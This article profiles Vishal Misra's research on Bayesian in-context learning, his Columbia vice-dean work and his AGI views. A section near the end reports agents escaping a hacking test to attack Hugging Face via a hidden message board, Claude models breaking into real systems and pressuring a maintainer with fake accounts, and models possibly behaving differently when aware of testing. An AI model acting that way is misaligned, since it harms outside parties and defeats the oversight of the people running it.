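When a prompt is new, an LLM has to rely on similar ones. It represents text as embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Dalal and Misra prove that nearby embeddings give similar next-token probabilities, but only by assuming that a blend of two embeddings gives the same blend of their probabilities. This assumption is very strong, because it can hold only within a limited region unless every prompt gives the same probabilities. Under it, probabilities change in a straight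 line as one moves in any direction, and a line that isn't flat eventually goes below 0 or above 1.

### Examples as evidence

The other half of the explanation is Bayesian updating, which means revising probabilities in the light of new evidence by Bayes' rule. Training gives the model its starting probabilities, and the examples in the prompt are the evidence. Suppose that only two formats are possible, an old one and a new one. The starting probabilities can then be written as two pseudo-counts, a and b, as if the model had already seen the old format a times and the new one b times. After n examples of the new format,

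probability of the new format = (b + n) / (a + b + n)

A model changes its predictions faster when its pseudo-counts are small. With a = 9 and b = 1, the new format starts at 1/10, or 0.10, and ten examples raise it to 11/20, or 0.55. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, it also starts at 0.10, but one example raises it to 1.1/2, or 0.55, and ten raise it to about 0.92.

Dalal and Misra use this to explain an earlier finding that larger LLMs adapt more readily when a prompt uses unfamiliar labels. They suggest that a larger model spreads its knowledge over more alternatives, which leaves smaller pseudo-counts for any two of them. But they chose the pseudo-counts in their examples by hand rather than estimating them from a real model, so the suggestion remains untested.

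A later version of the paper includes experiments with llama-3. By the third cricket example, the model assigned a high probability to the query format. Dalal and Misra also gave the model a news story with a fictitious chairman of the Federal Reserve, and it used his name when it continued the story. These results are consistent with Bayesian updating, but almost any method of learning from a prompt would produce them. Dalal and Misra acknowledge that other researchers had already described in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference.

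Some critics objected that anything can be called Bayesian. Misra thought they might have a point and began looking for a stricter test. By then OpenAI had stopped displaying the probabilities, so his group had built its own tool, TokenProbe, for models that anyone can download. A donation from Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computers, which Misra also used for the new experiments.

### Testing small models against exact answers

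In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) designed four tasks whose exact Bayesian answers they could calculate, and called them "Bayesian wind tunnels". They trained small models from scratch on each task, with a new hidden rule or set of facts in every sequence so that memorising old answers would not help.

- **Matching:** each of 20 inputs has its own output. The model sees some of the pairs and predicts the output for another input. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible ways to pair them.
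- **Hidden states:** a system moves at random between five states that the model cannot see, and each state tends to produce certain symbols. The model sees the symbols and has to keep track of the likely state.
- **Regression:** the model sees six noisy examples of a relationship between numbers and predicts a seventh result.
- **Recall:** the model reads 16 pairs of symbols, then receives the first half of a pair and has to supply the second.

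The main measure for the first two tasks is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a prediction. In the matching task, eight possible outputs remain after 12 pairs, and Bayes' rule gives each a probability of 1/8, so the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the model's prediction has an entropy of 2.9 bits, its error is 0.1 bits.

Agarwal and colleagues compared four designs. The transformer, which GPT-3 and most other LLMs use, has a mechanism called attention that can draw directly on any earlier token. The newer Mamba and the older LSTM instead compress earlier tokens into a running summary. The MLP is a plain network with no special way of handling sequences.

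| Model | Matching, error in bits | Hidden states, error in bits | Recall, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

They conclude that Bayesian inference needs three separate abilities: adding up evidence, tracking something that changes, and looking up an earlier item by its content. They think the transformer has all three, Mamba has the first two, and the LSTM has only the first. The evidence that Mamba lacks the third is weak, since it answered 97.8% of the recall questions correctly, although it needed two and a half times as much training as the transformer.

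The ranking on hidden states is also uncertain. A different transformer, optimised for that task but also with about 2.7 million parameters, had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than the figure in the table. It was trained on sequences of 20 symbols, and its error rose to 0.029 bits on sequences of 50.

Two predictions can have the same entropy and still favour different outcomes, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probabilities directly. In the matching task, the transformer put an average of 2.7% of its probability in the wrong place on new inputs. This error is small, but Misra overstated the result when he said on The a16z Show that the transformer was "matching the distribution perfectly".

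The "geometry" in the title refers to how the transformer arranges information internally. Its first layer represents the possible symbols along nearly separate directions, and later layers concentrate attention on the possibilities the evidence has not ruled out. When Agarwal and colleagues disabled any one layer of the matching model, the error rose more than tenfold.

The close match is less surprising given how these models learn. Training penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability, and Agarwal and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and capacity, the Bayesian predictor has the lowest penalty. The experiments add evidence about which small models can get close to it in practice. They provide less evidence about commercial LLMs, which learn from a huge mixture of text for which nobody can calculate the exact answer.

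### Where language models depart from Bayes' rule

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) studies an important kind of problem that Agarwal and colleagues excluded, in which the model must also work out what type of rule it faces. In one task, the hidden rule either shifts every number the same distance around a circle of 16 or pairs the numbers arbitrarily, and both types are equally likely at the start. If three examples all fit the same shift, the second would have fitted by luck with probability 1/15 under an arbitrary pairing, and the third with probability 1/14. The odds in favour of a shift are then 15 × 14 = 210 to 1, a probability of 0.995.

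A small transformer learned to make this judgement with an error of 0.12 bits when the symbols were ordinary numbers. When the symbols took on new meanings in every sequence, it failed, with an error of 1.28 bits, even though each sequence began with a key to them. A model 112 times larger also failed. Bayes' rule does not depend on what the symbols are called, so the failure came from what the transformers had learned. They did succeed with changing symbols when the rule generating each sequence needed no arithmetic, for example when applying it twice always led back to the starting symbol.

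Dalal and colleagues also tried leading commercial LLMs on these tasks. The LLMs' predictions moved in the right direction, but their error was about 55 times that of the small transformer trained for the purpose. This figure is rough because the researchers could see only the five most likely tokens or had to estimate probabilities from a few samples.

A different problem is that LLMs often change their predictions when someone reorders the examples in a prompt, as earlier studies found. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, Bayes' rule gives the same prediction for the next toss whatever order the heads and tails came in. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that this sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian updating, but argue that how much worse the predictions become matters more.

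They measured this on Qwen2.5-7B, an LLM that anyone can download. After 256 random zeros and ones, the model's prediction error for the next digit was 0.020 bits higher than that of Bayes' rule, which means it gave the actual outcome about 1.4% less probability on average. With so many examples, counting past results works almost as well as Bayes' rule, so this test alone is weak evidence of which method the model resembles. But Chlon and colleagues also tested shorter prompts, where the two methods differ more, and found the model closer to Bayes' rule.

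Their defence is weaker for harder problems. In a task with two input variables and 25 examples, the extra loss was 0.669 bits, which means about 37% less probability for the actual outcome. With 100 examples, it was still 0.318 bits.

LLMs can do much worse when they have to act on what they infer. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) had a model recommend one of three flights and then showed it which one the user preferred, over five rounds with new flights each time. Without extra training, Gemma-2 9B chose the same flight as an ideal Bayesian assistant only about a third of the time, roughly the rate expected from random guessing. Training on users' actual choices raised agreement to 69%, and training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%. An LLM can therefore learn to act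 more like a Bayesian on a particular task, but this one had not learned to do so from its general training.

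## Vice dean for computing and AI, and public views on AI, 2023–2026

Columbia Engineering made Misra its first vice dean of computing and AI while he was working out why LLMs learn from examples. An online directory lists January 2024 as his starting date. That fits Columbia Computer Science's *Chatting about AI with our New Vice Dean of AI and Computing*, which was online by 3 May 2024 and described him as "newly appointed".

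### What the vice dean does

Columbia Engineering lists the post in its dean's leadership team, beside vice deans for research and for engagement. The post covers only the engineering school. Garud Iyengar, director of the Data Science Institute, leads the university-wide programme, Columbia AI, and works with the engineering dean, Shih-Fu Chang, and the head of research, Jeannette Wing (Currin, 2025, *AI is Here. What Lies Ahead?*). Misra's visible work as vice dean has been in teaching, events and a partnership with industry.

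Chang and Misra described the school's plans to Currin in *Drafting the Blueprint for AI at Columbia Engineering*, an interview given about two years after ChatGPT's release. Chang said the school was spending about $10 million on a cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, for its own researchers. It was also helping to develop Empire AI, a $400 million computing project that New York State had launched with several institutions. Chang conceded that universities could not match companies' spending on training. Both men thought academics should instead try to explain how the models work, as Misra does in his own research.

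In his undergraduate class, Misra has ChatGPT solve an old homework problem and asks students to find and correct the subtle mistakes. He was also helping to develop a chatbot that works like a teaching assistant, giving hints and pointing students to course material without giving the answer. Misra said early signs suggested that students learned more with it, but he gave no figures.

The partnership, the Columbia–Dream Sports AI Innovation Center, opened in 2024 with money from Dream Sports, the Indian company behind the fantasy-sports app Dream11. Misra said it began when the school noticed that people in mechanical engineering, computer science and biomedical research were all working on AI for sport with little contact with one another. In September 2024, the partners held a symposium with academics and with AI specialists from the NBA and the New York Yankees.

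On 4 March 2025, Misra took part in two sessions of the Columbia AI Summit. He and Richard Zemel, a fellow computer scientist, moderated the opening talks. Young (2025) reports in *New Frontiers of AI* that one speaker, Elias Bareinboim, argued that AI needs to understand cause and effect, not only recognise patterns. A year later, Misra named AI's lack of causal understanding as one of two obstacles to AGI.

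He also helped lead a workshop on whether universities would have to reinvent themselves by 2035. He argued that AI lets students ask questions they would be embarrassed to raise in class. Wang (2025) reported in *Exploring AI's Role in Higher Education* that when a student asked whether majors would still exist, Misra said he expected them to survive in some form, because people have different strengths and "classrooms without structure would be chaotic".

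In November 2025 the school honoured him as RKS Family Professor of Computer Science. Richard Song, a 1992 Columbia graduate, funded the chair, according to Elliott (2025) in *2025 Archimedes Dinner Recognizes New Endowed Professors and Donors*.

### Views on ChatGPT and AI agents, 2023–2025

A few months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Misra told Columbia University that the chatbot was the first to hold engaging conversations and could become a very effective teaching tool. His main worry was that its design made it "bullshit confidently", a fault he saw in all LLMs.

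He made a similar point about GPT-4 in WIRED's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023). The model could solve equations and draw diagrams, he said, "but sometimes it fails at simple things". To illustrate this, WIRED asked for ten six-letter words with "k" as the third letter. Only four of the answers had a "k" there, and one of those, "Bekind", is not a word. Asked to pick out its mistakes, the model listed three answers that did have the "k" in the right place and missed two that did not. The test shows that a model can be good at hard tasks and still fail at easy ones, so a spelling failure is poor evidence that it cannot do hard things.

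In the interview with Currin, Misra complained that companies trained models by "brute force", with more data and more parameters. He doubted that anyone needed one model that understood both quantum gravity and the programming language Python, and he wanted universities to design smaller models for particular tasks. AskCricinfo fits this view poorly, because it used a general model, GPT-3, for a very narrow task.

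He was also confident about jobs, saying, "You're not going to lose your programming job because of AI." He compared AI to the camera, which freed painters from portraits and landscapes and led them towards Impressionism and Cubism. Painting flourished after photography, but that did little to help portrait painters who could not find other work, so the comparison does not show that individual programmers will keep their jobs.

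Misra was more cautious about AI agents, LLMs that can take actions such as sending emails or making payments. About three years after ChatGPT's release, he wrote that nobody was ready to let an agent book a holiday without checking the itinerary first. He felt the same about using agents in a company's mission-critical systems, according to Columbia Engineering's *Faculty Experts Dissect the Promise and Pitfalls of AI Agents*.

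### What would count as AGI

Misra's best-known claim about the limits of LLMs dates from October 2025, when Andreessen Horowitz released an interview with him titled "Why LLMs Can't Discover New Science". The notes to a16z Podcast's *Columbia CS Professor* (2025) list scientific discovery, hallucinations and "what real AGI would look like" among its subjects. When Misra returned to The a16z Show in March 2026, the host, Martin Casado, summarised the argument, and Misra agreed with the summary.

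Casado and Misra begin with the idea that the world is too complex to describe in full, so people describe it in simpler terms. They call this simpler description a manifold, a word from geometry for a curved surface or its equivalent in more dimensions. In their account, LLMs learn the manifold from what people have written. LLMs can move around on it by Bayesian updating and find connections that nobody had noticed, but they cannot create a new one. Misra's example of a new manifold is general relativity, in which Einstein replaced Newton's account of gravity with curved space and time.

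Misra therefore proposed testing for AGI by training an LLM only on physics from before 1911 or 1916 and seeing whether it comes up with relativity. "If it does, then we have AGI," he said. He called this a high bar and predicted that an LLM would fail. He rejected two easier standards, the Turing test (in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation) and doing economically useful work, because in his view LLMs had already met both.

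Einstein presented the final equations of general relativity in November 1915, so a model trained on everything before 1916 could have had them in its training text. The earlier date avoids this, although the text would still include special relativity, from 1905. The model would also have fewer clues than Misra suggested. Of the four he mentioned, the odd orbit of Mercury and the failure to detect changes in the speed of light were well known by then, but black holes and gravitational lensing became important because of Einstein's theory.

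Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed this test. An LLM could therefore fail it and still match people at most intellectual tasks, which is closer to what others mean by AGI.

Misra gave a second criterion in the same interview, saying that AGI will arrive when researchers solve two problems. One is plasticity, or continual learning. People keep learning all their lives, but an LLM's parameters stay fixed after training, so it starts each new conversation without anything it worked out in the last. Updating the parameters during use is risky because new learning can erase old learning, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

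The other problem is moving from correlation to causation. Misra relies here on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three levels of reasoning. A barometer shows how they differ:

1. Association: a falling needle means that a storm is likely.
2. Intervention: pushing the needle down by hand will not bring a storm.
3. Counterfactual: yesterday's storm would still have come if the needle had been stuck.

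Misra thinks deep learning reaches only the first level. He argued that when someone throws a pen at you, you duck because you simulate the throw in your head and see that the pen will hit you, not because you calculate probabilities.

He linked this to two measures of information. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a sequence is, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a model has learned only that the digits of π are equally common, each new digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of uncertainty. A million digits then carry about 3.32 million bits, yet a program of a few lines can print them all. Misra compared Einstein's equation to the short program and deep learning to the digit-by-digit predictor. He admitted that this gives researchers a direction but not a method. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every sequence.

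An LLM with fixed parameters might work out relativity in a single long session, which would pass the Einstein test without solving continual learning. Misra treats the two criteria as equivalent but does not show that they are.

Misra saw support for his view in work from the days before the recording, when the computer scientist Donald Knuth and a colleague used LLMs on a problem about Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. By Misra's account, the LLMs solved one case after another and kept a memory file of what had worked, which he called "hacking together plasticity". Then they got stuck, and Knuth used their solutions to write the proof. Misra's interpretation was that the LLMs had searched the existing manifold and Knuth had supplied the new one.

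### The Hugging Face hack

Misra dismissed the idea that LLMs might be conscious: "They are grains of silicon doing matrix multiplication." He was also unimpressed by reports that models had deceived people or resisted being shut down. He argued that people evolved to survive and reproduce, but an LLM only learns to predict the next token, so such behaviour must come from training data that includes science fiction and Reddit posts.

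In a much larger incident that summer, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when hundreds of them broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Olson's *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026), the attacks ran from May to late July. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described thousands of agents working together on a hidden message board and said about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reported that once the agents could communicate, they began picking up one another's tasks.

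Columbia Engineering (2026) published Misra's response on 14 September in *Columbia Experts Urge Calm Amid AI Panic*. He blamed the hack on lax security. "These AI agents don't have a volition of their own," he said. "They pursue only what the human behind them trained them to go after." His colleague Suman Jana, a security researcher, called claims that AI could cause human extinction "highly speculative" but thought AI could make human conflict much worse, for instance through cyberattacks or malicious biological research.

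Others also blamed OpenAI. Olson objected that calling the agents a civilisation or a conspiracy distracted from the company's failures. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She added that talk of autonomous machines suits OpenAI because it shifts responsibility away from the company and makes its products look powerful. Misra's view is well founded on this point, since agents that cannot reach the Internet cannot break into anyone's servers, however they were trained.

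But security is only part of the explanation if models with the same access behave differently. Two reports on Anthropic's models bear on this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the Internet. That is lax security, as Misra would expect. But Anthropic also faulted the models' behaviour, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

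In October, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on one of its own tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Here too, the testers had made this possible, by leaving Internet access on and switching off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. Attacks were no less frequent, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

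Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, which suggests that the danger depends on a model's training as well as on the security around it. The comparison is imperfect because the newer models also wrote more often that they were being tested, and some may have refrained from attacking for that reason.

None of this shows that the models had volition. An agent can do damage without volition if it has an objective, the skill to pursue it and access to something valuable. A chess program, for example, has no desires but can still trap its opponent's queen. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told PBS that developers train some agents to be highly persistent and sometimes give them impossible tasks. Such an agent may look for a way around the rules.

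In a comment on his blog, apparently written by him, the philosopher Maarten Boudry allows for both points. He distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which include their own survival, from the objectives that people give an AI system. He sees no sign that the Hugging Face agents have goals of the first kind, but accepts that AI systems pursuing complex objectives over long periods bring new risks.

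Misra's second sentence is harder to defend than his first. If "what the human behind them trained them to go after" means what the developers intended, the two reports contradict it, since nobody intended the models to attack strangers. If it means whatever behaviour the training rewarded, it may well be true, but it is not very reassuring, because developers can reward recklessness by accident. His explanation from March has a similar weakness. A model that learned to deceive from science fiction can still deceive people, and developers also reward agents for completing tasks, so next-token prediction is only part of modern training.

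### New results in mathematics

A harder test of Misra's claims about discovery came in October 2026, when Josh Alman, from Misra's department at Columbia, and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

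The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A well-known method takes about n² steps, and researchers had long assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They had assumed the same about the exponent of 3 for the all-pairs shortest paths problem, which asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Researchers have shown that many other problems in the field are hard if one of these assumptions holds. The new methods lower the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths.

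The saving is tiny in practice. For a billion numbers, n² divided by n^1.9992 is n^0.0008, or about 1.017, so the new method would save less than 2% of the time even if each step took no longer than before. The result matters because it shows that the assumptions were false.

This contradicts something Misra had agreed to in March, when Casado suggested that if everybody said X and only a little evidence pointed to Y, an LLM would always say X. "It'll always say X," Misra replied, and would treat Y as an anomaly. Researchers had overwhelmingly started from the two assumptions, yet a model trained on their work proved both assumptions wrong. Mathematics may be the easiest field in which to depart from past opinion, because a valid proof settles the matter however many people believed the opposite. Physics has no such check, so his claim could still hold there.

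The result also reverses the division of labour in Knuth's case, where, by Misra's account, the LLMs found examples and a person supplied the proof. This time the model supplied the proof and people improved it.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, also with the help of AI. In December, Google DeepMind announced that a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory (Radar Digital, 2026, *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*). The claim that "LLMs can't discover new science" is wrong if it covers mathematics.

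Misra's narrower claim, that LLMs cannot create a new manifold, is harder to judge. Some of the autumn's results fit it well. AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. But they used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine (2026) in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. Misra expects LLMs to make this kind of progress, by applying a great deal of computing power to an idea that people already had.

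The refutation of 3SUM is harder to classify. Every proof follows from accepted axioms, so a defender of Misra's view could say that this one only connects ideas that were already on the manifold. But the same would be true of nearly everything human mathematicians have proved. Misra has given no rule for deciding when a proof creates a new manifold, so a defender could reconcile his claim with any theorem an LLM might produce.

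The Einstein test does not have this weakness, because a model either arrives at relativity or it does not. The mathematical results do not pass this test or solve continual learning. They worked within accepted axioms, whereas Einstein had to give up accepted principles to explain observations. But the results show that a model can overturn a mathematical assumption that researchers had relied on for decades, even though no one has yet met either of Misra's criteria for AGI.
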